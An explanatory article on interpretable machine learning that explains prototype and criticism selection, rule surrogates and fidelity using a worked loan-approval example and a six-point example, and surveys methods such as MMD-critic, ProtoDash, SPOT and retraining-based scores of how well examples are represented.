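# Prototype explanations and rule surrogates for machine-learning models

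## What prototypes, surrogate rules and fidelity are

Prototype explanations and rule surrogates help people understand a machine-learning model or the data behind it. A prototype explanation presents a few typical examples that stand for many others. A rule surrogate is a short set of if-then statements, or a small decision tree, that copies the outputs of a more complicated model. Both belong to the field of explainable artificial intelligence. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) traces this field back to at least the early 1990s. Interest is greatest where a prediction can lead to someone being denied parole, credit or medical care, and where neither that person nor the staff who use the system can see what the prediction is based on.

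### Classifiers and decision boundaries

Most of the models in question are classifiers, functions that take a description of a case and return one label, or class, from a fixed list, such as "approve" or "refuse". The description consists of features, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. A learning algorithm builds the function from training data, a collection of past cases with their correct labels, and developers then measure its performance on test data (Guidotti and colleagues, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, 2018).

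Take a lender that once lent to everybody who asked, and so knows who repaid. It trains a classifier on those records. Real classifiers may contain millions of learned numbers, but suppose this one comes down to a formula simple enough to check by hand: subtract twice the applicant's debt from the applicant's income, both in thousands, and approve if the resulting score is at least 30. For ten applicants from the records, the formula gives four approvals:

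| Applicant | Income | Debt | District | Score | Model's output | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 5 | North | 56 | approve | yes |
| B | 62 | 8 | North | 46 | approve | yes |
| C | 56 | 9 | North | 38 | approve | yes |
| D | 45 | 3 | South | 39 | approve | no |
| E | 48 | 12 | South | 24 | refuse | yes |
| F | 58 | 18 | South | 22 | refuse | no |
| G | 35 | 6 | South | 23 | refuse | no |
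| H | 28 | 3 | South | 22 | refuse | no |
| I | 52 | 15 | South | 22 | refuse | no |
| J | 30 | 10 | South | 10 | refuse | no |

On a chart with debt along the bottom and income up the side, the applicants are ten dots and the formula is a sloping line, income = 30 + 2 × debt. The output is "approve" on and above the line and "refuse" below it. This line is the model's decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs where the output changes from one class to another. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) formally defines the boundary as the set of inputs at which an arbitrarily small change can switch the predicted class. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10 is exactly on the lender's boundary, so any drop in income changes the output to "refuse".

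When a model uses only two features, its decision boundary can be drawn as a line on a chart. A photograph has a dimension for every pixel value, so the boundary is a surface that nobody can see directly. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, note that a classifying network can be described entirely by its boundaries, but that flattening them onto a plane distorts distances and can put different inputs in the same spot. Prototypes and rules are substitutes for a picture of the boundary. A prototype marks one point in a crowded part of the space, while a rule assigns an output to a whole region.

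### Prototypes and criticisms

A prototype is an example, or part of one, that stands for many similar cases in a dataset or class. A criticism is an example that a chosen set of prototypes represents badly. Among the ten applicants, B could stand for those with high incomes and modest debts, I for those with middling incomes and heavy debts, and G for those with low incomes. Six of the other seven applicants lie within 8 units of one of these prototypes, measured in a straight line on the chart. D lies more than 10 units from the nearest prototype, so D is the criticism.

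D shows why criticisms matter. The model approves D, but the prototype nearest to D is G, whom the model refuses. A loan officer who had seen only the three prototypes would probably expect the model to refuse D as well.

Whether an example is a criticism depends on which prototypes someone chose. If the lender added D to the prototypes, D would stop being a criticism, even though the loan records stayed the same. A well-represented example has enough similar training data that a model handles it the same way whether or not it was trained on that example. To find out whether D is well represented, the lender has to look at the training records and the models trained on them.

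The model played no part in the choice of B, G and I. If the lender replaced its formula with one that approves everybody, the same three applicants would still be the prototypes. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of explanations that use real training examples, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) find that most methods select prototypes without using the model. Such prototypes describe the data. The survey also covers methods that involve the model. An analyst can run a finished model on the prototypes and criticisms to look for weak spots, or pick the prototypes using the model's outputs or its latent space, the space of internal number vectors into which a network turns its inputs. Developers can also build the prototypes into the model, so that it classifies a new input by its similarity to them.

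### Rules and surrogates

A rule is an if-then statement with conditions on input features and an output as its conclusion. A decision tree is a branching series of such conditions, and Guidotti and colleagues note that each path from root to leaf can be read as a rule. A proposed rule for the lender might be "if income is at least 50 and debt is at most 10, approve; otherwise refuse."

A set of rules is a surrogate when its purpose is to reproduce another model's outputs in order to explain that model. Usually, an analyst feeds the model a set of inputs, records its outputs, and fits the simpler rules to those outputs instead of to the true labels. The analyst must be able to query the model but doesn't need access to its formula.

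The "approve" condition holds for A, B and C. Its coverage, the share of all inputs that satisfy the condition, is 3/10. Its precision, the share of those inputs for which the model gives the rule's output, is 3/3. Everyone else falls under "otherwise refuse", which has a coverage of 7/10 and a precision of 6/7, because the model approves D.

The chart shows why the rule misses D. The rule's two conditions form a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides, while the model's boundary is a sloping line. The rectangle touches the line at one corner, at an income of 50 and a debt of 10, and the rest of it lies on the approving side, so the "approve" rule would have perfect precision on any set of applicants. But the rule leaves out applicants in the wedge between the rectangle and the line, including D, whom the model approves. Lowering the income threshold to 45 would include D and make the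 rule match the model on all ten applicants, but the rule would then approve an eleventh applicant with an income of 46 and a debt of 9, whom the model would refuse. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish surrogates that need to agree with the model only on a finite set of points from those that must agree with it everywhere in a stated region. Most surrogates in use meet only the first, weaker requirement.

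The lender's two-part rule is a global explanation, since it gives an output for every possible applicant. A local explanation describes a single prediction and its surroundings. For D, it could be "if income is at least 44 and debt is at most 7, approve." Every applicant who meets those conditions scores at least 30, so the statement is always true of the model, but it covers only A and D. This narrow scope is often useful, because a simple surrogate is unlikely to follow all of a twisting boundary but may follow a short stretch closely. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) illustrates this with a straight-line surrogate for one small region.

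### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the surrogate and the model give the same output. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) calculates it by dividing the number of matches by the number of inputs. The lender's rule matches the model on every applicant except D, so its fidelity is 9/10. Multiplying coverage by precision for each outcome and adding the results gives the same figure: 3/10 × 3/3 for the approvals plus 7/10 × 6/7 for the refusals. According to the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025), some researchers use "fidelity" to mean the precision of a single rule. By that definition, the "approve" rule alone would have a fidelity of 3/3.

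Accuracy is calculated the same way, but it compares outputs with the truth, which here means who repaid. The model approves D, who did not repay, and refuses E, who did, so its accuracy is 8/10. The rule correctly refuses D and is wrong only about E, so its accuracy is 9/10.

The rule is therefore more accurate than the model because of D, the one case where they disagree, even though that disagreement lowers the rule's fidelity. On E, the rule repeats the model's mistake, which counts as a success for fidelity but an error for accuracy. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, makes the general point that a surrogate may faithfully reproduce a model's errors, so fidelity and accuracy need to be assessed separately. Which one matters depends on what the rules are for. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*,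 distinguish rules meant to explain a model, which researchers should judge by fidelity, from rules meant to replace it, which they should judge by accuracy on new cases. They add that earlier work on extracting rules from large collections of decision trees mostly reported predictive performance and left fidelity out.

A fidelity figure also means little without the inputs it was measured on. On ten people just like D, the lender's rule would have a fidelity of zero, even though neither the rule nor the model had changed. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that no single explanation that simplifies a model can stay faithful to it under every distribution of inputs. Another weakness of the score is that a rule that refused everyone would already reach 6/10.

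### Explaining a finished model or building an interpretable one

So far, we have assumed that the lender keeps its formula and wants an explanation of it, which researchers call post hoc explanation. The lender could instead replace the formula with the rule, an approach called interpretability by design. The rule would then be the model, so the lender would need to check only its accuracy, not its fidelity to the formula.

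Rudin argues for the second wherever the stakes are high. An explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time, as the lender's rule does, is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody who relies on it can tell which one. If it always agreed, the original model would be unnecessary. Rudin also does not accept that simple models must predict worse. COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, draws on more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predict rearrest just as accurately.

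That comparison comes from tabular data with meaningful features, where Rudin's case is strongest. Vidal and Ferry also prefer interpretable models for high-stakes uses, but hold that in many situations complex models predict better and need to be explained afterwards.

### What the data contain, what the model does, and why

People who ask for "an explanation" may want to know any of three things: what the data contain (which kinds of applicant are common in the records and which are rare), what the model does (which outputs go with which inputs), or why it does so (which features the output depends on and how).

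Prototypes chosen from the data describe the data. They show what the model does only if someone runs the model on them, and then only at a handful of points. A guess about D based on those points would have been wrong. Prototypes show almost nothing about why the model gives its outputs, unless the model itself calculates with prototypes. Even then, as Poché and colleagues observe, a person may think the network matched two images by colour when it matched them by shape.

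A surrogate rule mainly describes what the model does, and fidelity measures how accurately it does so. The rule is a poor guide to the data, because it is fitted to the model's outputs and does not reflect the fact that E repaid. It is harder to tell whether the rule also explains why the model decides as it does, and a high fidelity score can mislead here. A, B and C all live in the northern district, and the other seven applicants live in the southern one. The rule "if the applicant lives in the north, approve; otherwise refuse" therefore has the same fidelity, precision and coverage as the rule about income and debt, even though the model's formula does not include district. If A moved to the south, the model would still approve A, but the district rule would switch to "refuse".

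Rudin's more serious example is models that predict rearrest. Most of them use age and criminal history and do not use race explicitly, but in the American data race is correlated with both. A surrogate could therefore match such a model's outputs quite well with the rule that people will be arrested because they are black, even though the model does not compute its predictions that way.

The district rule fails a broader requirement, faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depends on. Bonasera and Carrizosa similarly distinguish external fidelity, which is agreement in outputs, from internal fidelity, which is agreement in how the model and surrogate reach them. Even the rule about income and debt lacks internal fidelity. It uses the right features, but it has two fixed thresholds, while the model's formula lets extra income make up for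 extra debt. Raising C's debt from 9 to 11 therefore changes the rule's output but not the model's. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, found that in these much larger systems, too, matching predictions did not guarantee that two models relied on the same parts of the input.

Anyone can settle such questions about the lender's formula by reading it, but this doesn't work for a large network. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that researchers have to judge faithfulness through indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. It also warns against confusing faithfulness with plausibility, since a persuasive explanation may still misrepresent the model.

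None of the three answers explains why people repay. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model would not settle this, because a model can track an outcome without matching the process that produces it. A faithful account of the formula shows that debt lowers the score, but the lender would need evidence about borrowers to learn whether debt makes them default.

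### Kinds of evidence

Retraining experiments remove examples from the training data, retrain the model and compare the results, which can show whether a case like D had enough support from similar records. Perturbation tests change an input in a controlled way, such as moving A to the south, and can expose an explanation that names the wrong feature. Agreement scores such as the 9/10 measure how well a surrogate reproduces the model's outputs on a given set of inputs. Proofs can extend a claim to every input in a stated region, as with the local rule for D, but only for models where such a proof is feasible. Interventions change a network's internal numbers and compare the effect with what the surrogate predicts, so they come closest to testing why an output occurs. Experiments with people measure whether an explanation helps them predict a model's outputs or catch its mistakes, though people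 can find an explanation convincing when it is wrong about the model.

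## Choosing a few examples to summarise a dataset

Anyone can pick sensible prototypes for ten loan applicants by looking at a chart, but this is impractical for a few thousand images. A dataset of 7,291 scanned digits, for example, contains more than 10³² different sets of ten. Researchers therefore treat the choice as an optimisation problem. They define a score for how well a small set represents the whole dataset, then use an algorithm to search for a high-scoring set.

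The numbers 0, 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9 are enough to show how such scores work. They form a group of three, a group of two, and a single point between the two groups.

### Covering each class

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, start from labelled data. They draw a ball of fixed radius around each prototype. The balls of one class should cover as many training examples of that class as possible and as few examples of other classes as possible, and there should be few of them. The best set of prototypes is the one that minimises

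uncovered examples + wrong coverings + λ × number of prototypes.

A wrong covering occurs when an example lies inside the ball of another class's prototype. Bien and Tibshirani generally set λ to 1 divided by the number of examples, so the last term only breaks ties. The problem splits into a separate one for each class, but each of these is a version of set cover, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is always both fast and exact. They prefer a greedy algorithm. At every step it adds the candidate with the largest value of

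newly covered examples of its own class − examples of other classes in its ball − λ,

and it stops when no candidate has a positive value.

Suppose 0, 1 and 2 belong to one class and 5, 8 and 9 to another, so that λ is 1/6. With a radius of 1.5, the ball around 1 covers its whole class and nothing else, for a value of 3 − 0 − 1/6. The ball around 8 covers 8 and 9. The ball around 5 covers only 5, but its value is still positive, at 1 − 1/6. The algorithm therefore returns 1, 8 and 5. With a radius of 3.5, the ball around 8 also covers 5, so two prototypes, 1 and 8, are enough.

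Bien and Tibshirani show the first 88 prototypes that their method selects from a dataset of US Postal Service digits. Some of the sevens have a serif and others do not, but none looks much like a one. The prototypes include many more zeros than ones, although the dataset contains roughly equal numbers of each, because people write zeros in more varied ways. The number of prototypes in a class therefore reflects how varied the class is more than how many examples it has.

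The method compares examples using only the dissimilarity between each pair, so it also works on data with no natural coordinates, such as protein strings. However, it needs labels, and it treats every example inside a ball as equally well covered, no matter how far the example is from the centre.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Another approach treats the dataset and the prototypes as two distributions and compares them. If the prototypes summarise the data well, any reasonably smooth function should have nearly the same average over both. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between the two averages for any function in a chosen family.

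The family comes from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two examples are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which can be exp(−(x − y)²) for the six points. It equals 1 for identical points, 0.368 for points one unit apart, 0.018 at two units and practically 0 beyond that. Placing a copy of the kernel on each data point and averaging the copies gives a smooth function that is high where data are dense. Doing the same with the prototypes gives a second function.

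Both landscapes are vectors in a space where the inner product of the copies centred on x and y is k(x, y). In that space, the average of f over a set of points is the inner product of f with the set's landscape. The difference between the two averages is therefore the inner product of f with the difference between the two landscapes. If f may have a length of at most 1, this product is largest when f points in the same direction as the difference, and its value is then the length of the difference. Squaring that length and multiplying out leaves only kernel values:

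MMD² = average k(data, data) − 2 × average k(data, prototypes) + average k(prototypes, prototypes).

Each average runs over all pairs, including each point paired with itself. The function f that attains the maximum is the witness function. Up to scale, it is

witness(x) = average k(x, data) − average k(x, prototypes).

The witness function is positive where the data are denser than the prototypes and negative where they are sparser. *Comparative Document Summarisation via Classification* (Bista, Mathews and colleagues, 2018) gives another interpretation of MMD, based on a simple classifier that assigns each example to the nearer of two group averages. MMD is small when this classifier cannot tell the prototypes from the rest of the data.

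### MMD-critic on six points

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, use MMD to choose prototypes and the witness function to choose criticisms. Their algorithm, MMD-critic, does not need labels. The first term of MMD² is the same for every set of prototypes, so minimising MMD² amounts to maximising

score = 2 × average k(data, prototypes) − average k(prototypes, prototypes).

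A set of prototypes scores higher when they are similar to many data points (the first term) and lower when they are similar to each other (the second term). Jitkrittum (2017), in lecture slides on the paper, calls these terms relevancy and redundancy. The algorithm repeatedly adds the point that gives the highest score until it has the requested number of prototypes.

| Point | Average similarity to the six points | Score as only prototype | Score together with 1 | Witness for prototypes 1 and 8 |
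|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.231 | −0.538 | −0.164 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.289 | −0.421 | | −0.211 |
| 2 | 0.231 | −0.538 | −0.164 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.167 | −0.667 | −0.044 | 0.167 |
| 8 | 0.228 | −0.544 | 0.017 | −0.272 |
| 9 | 0.228 | −0.544 | 0.017 | 0.044 |

Point 1 has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.368 to each of points 0 and 2, and almost 0 to the others, so its average similarity is 1.736/6 = 0.2893. Its score as the only prototype is 2 × 0.2893 − 1 = −0.421, the highest in the column, so the algorithm picks point 1.

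For a pair, the relevancy term is the sum of the two average similarities. Adding 8 gives 0.2893 + 0.2280 − (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.017. Adding 0 gives 0.2893 + 0.2310 − (1 + 1 + 0.3679 + 0.3679)/4 = −0.164, which is lower because 0 and 1 are similar and so partly redundant. The algorithm picks 8, which ties with 9 to three decimals but scores higher in the fifth because it is closer to 5. MMD² falls from 0.650 with one prototype to 0.212 with two.

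The criticism is whichever of the four remaining points has the largest absolute value of the witness function. That point is 5, by a wide margin. The witness function there is 0.1667 − (0.0000 + 0.0001)/2 = 0.167, while at 0 it is 0.2310 − (0.3679 + 0)/2 = 0.047.

When choosing several criticisms, MMD-critic adds the logarithm of the determinant of the criticisms' kernel matrix to the sum of their absolute witness values. This term discourages near-duplicates. It would lower the score by 0.145 for two criticisms one unit apart, and would not lower it for two distant ones.

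The paper appeared at NIPS (2016), which published referees' reports alongside it. One referee objected that the criticism step looks like a way of selecting outliers, and that the experiments did not compare it with any existing method for detecting outliers. The objection fits the six-point example, where 5 is the most isolated point. But the witness function depends on the prototypes as well as the data, so it can also flag a crowded region that the prototypes miss.

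Kim and colleagues tested the prototypes by giving each test digit the label of its nearest prototype. In the results that Jitkrittum reproduces, MMD-critic made about as many errors as Bien and Tibshirani's method, or fewer, and its advantage was clearest when only a few prototypes were used. The results of a small pilot study with people also favoured showing criticisms next to prototypes.

### What the greedy guarantee covers

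A greedy algorithm never revisits a choice, so it may miss the best set. However, a classical theorem guarantees that the greedy set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible score for its size if the score meets three conditions. The score must be zero for the empty set. It must be monotone, meaning that adding a prototype never lowers it. It must also be submodular, meaning that adding a given prototype raises the score of a small set at least as much as that of a larger set that contains the small one.

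Whether MMD-critic's score meets these conditions depends on the kernel. Szabó (2017), in lecture slides that carry the paper's title, lists four requirements that are together meant to be sufficient for n data points:

- no kernel value is negative;
- every point has the same positive similarity to itself;
- that self-similarity exceeds the sum of the point's similarities to all the others;
- no two different points have a similarity above the self-similarity divided by n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3.

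The last requirement is strict. For six points the divisor is 273, so no two points may have a similarity above 0.0037, but the similarity of 0 and 1 is 0.368, about a hundred times the limit. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the worked example, although the greedy rule does find the best pair. For the 7,291 postal digits, the limit is below three trillionths. A narrow enough Gaussian kernel can meet it, but would rate any two images as almost completely dissimilar, and so would not be useful for measuring similarity.

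The theorem also fails when the first prototype is added. If all points are completely dissimilar, all four requirements hold, but a single prototype scores 2/n − 1, which is negative for more than two points. The empty set scores 0, so adding the first prototype lowers the score, and the score can be monotone only after that. In practice, the support for MMD-critic's greedy search comes from its test results.

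Greedy search does not always perform best. Bista and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy to pick news articles that represent one month and differ from those of other months. They compared greedy selection with a search that moves the prototypes continuously through the feature space before replacing them with real articles. The continuous search performed best in 14 of 24 automatic tests, and they suspect that it suits this task because the task requires only a few prototypes.

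### ProtoDash: learned weights

MMD-critic gives every prototype the same weight, although 1 stands for a group of three and 8 for a group of two. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, let the weights vary. Their algorithm looks for prototypes s and weights w(s) ≥ 0 that minimise

average k(data, data) − 2 × Σ w(s) × average k(data, s) + Σ Σ w(s) w(t) k(s, t),

where the double sum runs over all pairs of prototypes s and t. If every weight is 1 divided by the number of prototypes, this is MMD² again. The weights cannot be negative, so that people can read them as degrees of importance.

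At each step ProtoDash adds the point j with the largest value of

average k(data, j) − Σ w(s) k(s, j),

and then recalculates all the weights. This expression is the witness function with weighted prototypes. In other words, the point that the current prototypes most underrepresent becomes the next prototype. On the six points, ProtoDash also picks 1 and then 8, with weights of 0.289 and 0.228, and the discrepancy falls to 0.093, less than half of MMD-critic's 0.212. The next prototype would be 5.

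With free weights, adding a prototype never lowers the best achievable score, because its weight can be zero. The score is now only approximately submodular, but Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove that the greedy set still reaches at least a fraction 1 − exp(−3cγ/4C) of the best score, where γ measures how close the score is to being submodular, and c and C are bounds on its curvature. The result holds for any symmetric positive definite kernel and doesn't require similarities to be tiny. The fraction is always positive but can be very small, for instance when the data contain near-duplicates.

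ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. In one experiment, the researchers kept the same 1,500 handwritten digits as candidates and varied the dataset that the prototypes had to represent. When that dataset contained only images of one digit, ProtoDash selected images of that digit almost exclusively.

### SPOT: optimal transport

MMD compares averages, so it does not match individual data points with individual prototypes. Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra (2021), in *SPOT*, use optimal transport, which measures the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Moving a unit of weight from a prototype to a data point has a cost, such as the squared distance between them. SPOT leaves the prototypes' weights free, so the cheapest plan supplies each data point from its nearest prototype. If similarity is a large constant minus this cost, the score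 becomes

Σ over data points of (weight of the point × its similarity to the nearest prototype).

A prototype's weight is then the total weight of the data points it represents. When the prototypes come from the dataset they represent, maximising this score is the same as k-medoids, an older clustering method whose cluster centres must be actual data points.

The score is always monotone and submodular, so the greedy algorithm has the 63% guarantee without any conditions on a kernel. The six points show that its result can still be far from the best in terms of distance. The total squared distance from the points to their nearest prototype is 75 if 5 is the only prototype and at least 99 for any other single point, so the greedy algorithm starts with 5. It then adds 1, which reduces the total to 27. The best pair is 1 and 8, with a total of 12. The greedy result still satisfies the guarantee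 because the guarantee applies to similarity, and the large constant in the similarity gives both pairs high scores.

In *ProtoBandit*, Roy Chaudhuri, Jawanpuria and Mishra (2022) prove that SPOT's greedy rule selects the same points as the first stage of a standard k-medoids algorithm. That algorithm's second stage tries to replace the chosen points with better ones. Here, replacing 5 with 8 would give the best pair.

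The greedy version nevertheless did well in SPOT's own experiments. The researchers took photographs of objects from four sources, such as webcams and an online shop, and used prototypes from one source to classify images from another. Over the twelve combinations, SPOT's average accuracy was 86%, against 73% for MMD-critic and 72% for ProtoDash. Part of the difference came from a transport step that shifts the prototypes towards the new source. MMD-critic reached 77% when the same step was added. Such tests measure how well the prototypes recover the labels in a dataset, and do not examine any other model trained on it.

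### Whether a prototype is well represented

It is tempting to assume that the training data support a prototype well and a criticism badly. But on the six points, whether 5 is one or the other depends on the method and its settings:

| Method and setting | Prototypes, in order | Status of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Covering, radius 1.5 | 1, 8, 5 | prototype |
| Covering, radius 3.5 | 1, 8 | covered by 8 |
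| MMD-critic, kernel exp(−(x − y)²), two prototypes | 1, 8 | criticism |
| MMD-critic, same kernel, three prototypes | 1, 8, 5 | prototype |
| MMD-critic, kernel exp(−(x − y)²/100), two prototypes | 5, 2 | prototype |
| SPOT, squared distance | 5, 1 | prototype |

The data are the same each time, and 5 is at least three units from every other point. MMD-critic picks 5 as its third prototype because it has not yet chosen anything similar. The points 0 and 9 are not prototypes in any row, although each has a neighbour one unit away.

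The wider kernel reverses the roles of 1 and 5. Distant points now count as fairly similar, so 5, in the middle, has the highest average similarity (0.885, against 0.829 for 1) and becomes the first prototype, followed by 2. The witness function at 1 is then 0.829 − (0.852 + 0.990)/2 = −0.092, the largest absolute value among the remaining points, so 1 is the criticism. An analyst could produce the same effect by accident by keeping the original kernel but recording the points in centimetres instead of millimetres.

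The negative sign means that the prototypes are too dense around 1, so a criticism need not come from a sparse region. Kim and colleagues choose criticisms by the largest absolute witness values, but Williamson and Henderson (2020), in *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets*, use the largest signed values, which would make 9 the criticism.

Williamson and Henderson also show that the choice of prototypes depends heavily on the sample. They drew two random sets of 250 portraits from American school yearbooks of the 1990s and selected weighted prototypes for each from the same pool of 15,367 photographs. The two selections had no photograph in common. A photograph's absence from a selection is therefore weak evidence that it is unusual. To make datasets comparable, they propose using the same prototypes for every dataset and varying only the weights.

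Methods that use only the features can also mislead because they ignore labels. In the lender's records, the applicant nearest to E is I, five units away. A score based on income and debt would count I as support for E, but E repaid and I did not. If a model were trained without E, the remaining record closest to E would have the opposite label.

None of these selections involves a model, and neither did the choice of B, G and I. Kim and colleagues used one for photographs of dogs, calculating similarities from the 2,048 numbers that an image network produces for each picture. The criticisms included a black-and-white photograph, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. This result describes the data as that network encodes them, and a different network might yield different criticisms.

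*Tree Space Prototypes* (2016) ties the selection more closely to the model, a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees that vote. Two examples count as close if they often end up in the same leaf, so two applicants who differ only in a feature that no tree uses are as close as possible. The prototypes are examples that have many close neighbours in their own class and are far from other classes. They come nearer to showing which cases the forest treats alike. But the forest was trained on these examples, so its measure of closeness cannot show how it would have handled one of them if that example had been left out of training.

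## Scoring and retraining experiments on how well examples are represented

To find out whether an example is well represented, researchers have to train models, change the data or the input, and compare the outputs.

### Five scores

Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, tried five ways of scoring how well examples are represented. They left "well represented" undefined to see how far several plausible definitions agree. In the table, fᵢ(x) is the list of class probabilities that network i gives for the input x.

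| Score | Formula | Well-represented examples have |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary distance | smallest length of a change δ for which x + δ gets a different class from x | a large distance |
| Holdout retraining | Σ (p − q) ln(p/q) over the classes, with probabilities p before and q after retraining | a small change |
| Ensemble agreement | average of JS(fᵢ(x), fⱼ(x)) over all pairs of networks | a small divergence |
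| Ensemble confidence | average over all networks of the largest probability in fᵢ(x) | high confidence |
| Privacy | smallest ε at which privately trained networks reliably classify x correctly | a small ε |

An adversarial attack finds the boundary distance by searching for a tiny change to an input that switches the predicted class. The lender's formula needs no search, because the distance is |income − 2 × debt − 30| / √5, which gives 4.0 for D and 3.6 for C. By this score C is worse represented than D, although C has a neighbour six units away and D has none within nine.

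The retraining score measures how much a network's predictions for an example change with further training. Carlini and colleagues train a network as usual, then continue training it on held-out data, at a lower learning rate, until the loss stops falling. Suppose the network first gives an image probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 for two classes. If these become 0.88 and 0.12, the score is 0.004. If they become 0.60 and 0.40, the score is 0.54. The researchers found it important to start from the trained network, because when they trained the second network from scratch, the randomness of training made the rankings unstable.

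The ensemble scores compare many networks that differ in size, training subset or random starting point. For ImageNet, the ensemble had eleven ready-made networks. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical lists of probabilities and ln 2 for lists with no class in common. Confidence does not depend on the true label, so a network that is confidently wrong about an image still raises that image's score.

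The privacy score uses differentially private training, which adds noise and limits how much any single example can affect the network. The simplest form of the guarantee is that including an example multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. For example, if ε is 1 and networks trained without a certain image classify it correctly in 10% of runs, networks trained with it can do so in at most 27% of runs. If a network with a small ε classifies an image correctly, this is therefore mostly due to other images. Carlini and colleagues count a classification as reliable if 90% of the less private networks also classify the image correctly.

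### Correlations and human ratings

They calculated the scores on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). The scores correlated strongly overall. Agreement and confidence correlated most, as expected, because both are based on similar ensembles. The very strong correlation between boundary distance and holdout retraining on the three smaller datasets is more informative, because the procedures have little in common. An image close to the boundary is sensitive to both, since an attack moves the image towards the boundary and retraining moves the boundary itself.

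On ImageNet, boundary distance correlated best with the two ensemble scores. Carlini and colleagues suspect that confidence predicts distance better on a harder task. On MNIST, networks give most images, even mislabelled ones, a probability of at least 0.999.

The five scores could agree with each other without matching what people consider a good example, so the researchers asked 400 online raters to judge over 100,000 images from the three smaller datasets. Each rater saw grids of nine random images from one class and picked either the best or the worst. The picks correlated with all five scores. For example, 25% of the images picked as the worst MNIST digit were in the lowest tenth by boundary distance, compared with the 10% expected from random picking.

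In a side study, 50 raters saw identical grids. They agreed 80% of the time on the worst image but only 27% of the time on the best, compared with 11% expected by chance. The ratings are therefore better evidence for the low end of the scores than for the high end. Raters looking for the worst image had to choose a wrongly labelled one if they saw any, and otherwise the one that was hardest to recognise, so they were judging label errors and difficulty, and rarity only indirectly.

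### Memorised exceptions and uncommon submodes

Carlini and colleagues used disagreements between the scores to sort images into types. They combined boundary distance with holdout retraining, and agreement with confidence, because the two scores in each pair correlated strongly.

| Type | Boundary distance and retraining | Agreement and confidence | Privacy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised exception | worst half | best quarter | worst half | "shirt" that looks like a dress |
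| Uncommon submode | best half | best half | worst quarter | "1" with serifs |
| Canonical prototype | among the best | among the best | among the best | clearly recognisable aeroplane |

One Fashion-MNIST image labelled "shirt" looks like a dress. Ordinary networks are confident about it, but it lies relatively close to the decision boundary, and private networks tend to misclassify it. This combination suggests that the ordinary networks learned the image as an individual exception. The same set contained "shirts" that look like shorts, T-shirts or pullovers, some of them probably mislabelled.

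Serif "1"s form a group large enough for ordinary networks to learn well but small enough for the noise in private training to obscure. The selection included every serif "1" in the MNIST training set. If the private network does worse on these digits, the remedy is to collect more of them. Collecting more "shirts" that look like dresses, however, would only add confusion.

The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. Carlini and colleagues had no list of true exceptions and checked the resulting types by looking at the pictures. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) describes a benchmark that creates known cases by switching labels, shifting images until part is cut off, or magnifying them twofold. Researchers can then check whether a score finds the altered examples.

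### Training on typical or atypical examples

Whether atypical images make the best small training set depends on the dataset. Carlini and colleagues ranked the images in each training set by boundary distance and trained networks on slices of 5,000. On MNIST, the 5,000 worst-represented digits worked best, with a test accuracy of nearly 99%. On CIFAR-10, the best slice was ranks 30,000 to 35,000 out of 50,000, with an accuracy of 77%. The middle of the ranking also worked best on Fashion-MNIST.

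The researchers attribute the difference to how hard the datasets are. Nearly all MNIST digits are easy, so a network gains most from the unusual ones. CIFAR-10 is too hard to learn from 5,000 unusual photographs alone, and its unusual images, like those in Fashion-MNIST, include more misleading ones. About 10% of the 5,000 worst-represented images met the definition of memorised exceptions. Putting wrong labels on 10% of any slice reduced accuracy by about 10%.

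As the amount of training data grew, training on atypical images began to work better than training on typical ones, at roughly 10,000 images on Fashion-MNIST and 20,000 on CIFAR-10. Networks trained only on typical images were still extremely accurate on typical test images, and almost all of their loss in accuracy was on atypical ones. On these two datasets, networks trained on 5,000 typical images were also about twice as robust to adversarial changes as those trained on 5,000 outliers, but no more robust than networks trained on all the data.

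Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning with Emergent Data-Driven Prototypicality*, found a similar trade-off on MNIST when they scored each image by how close it is to the others. Training on the most atypical 10% gave accuracy 16.54 points higher than training on the most typical 10%. But removing the most atypical 1% from the full dataset raised accuracy under attack from 84.72% to 93.42%.

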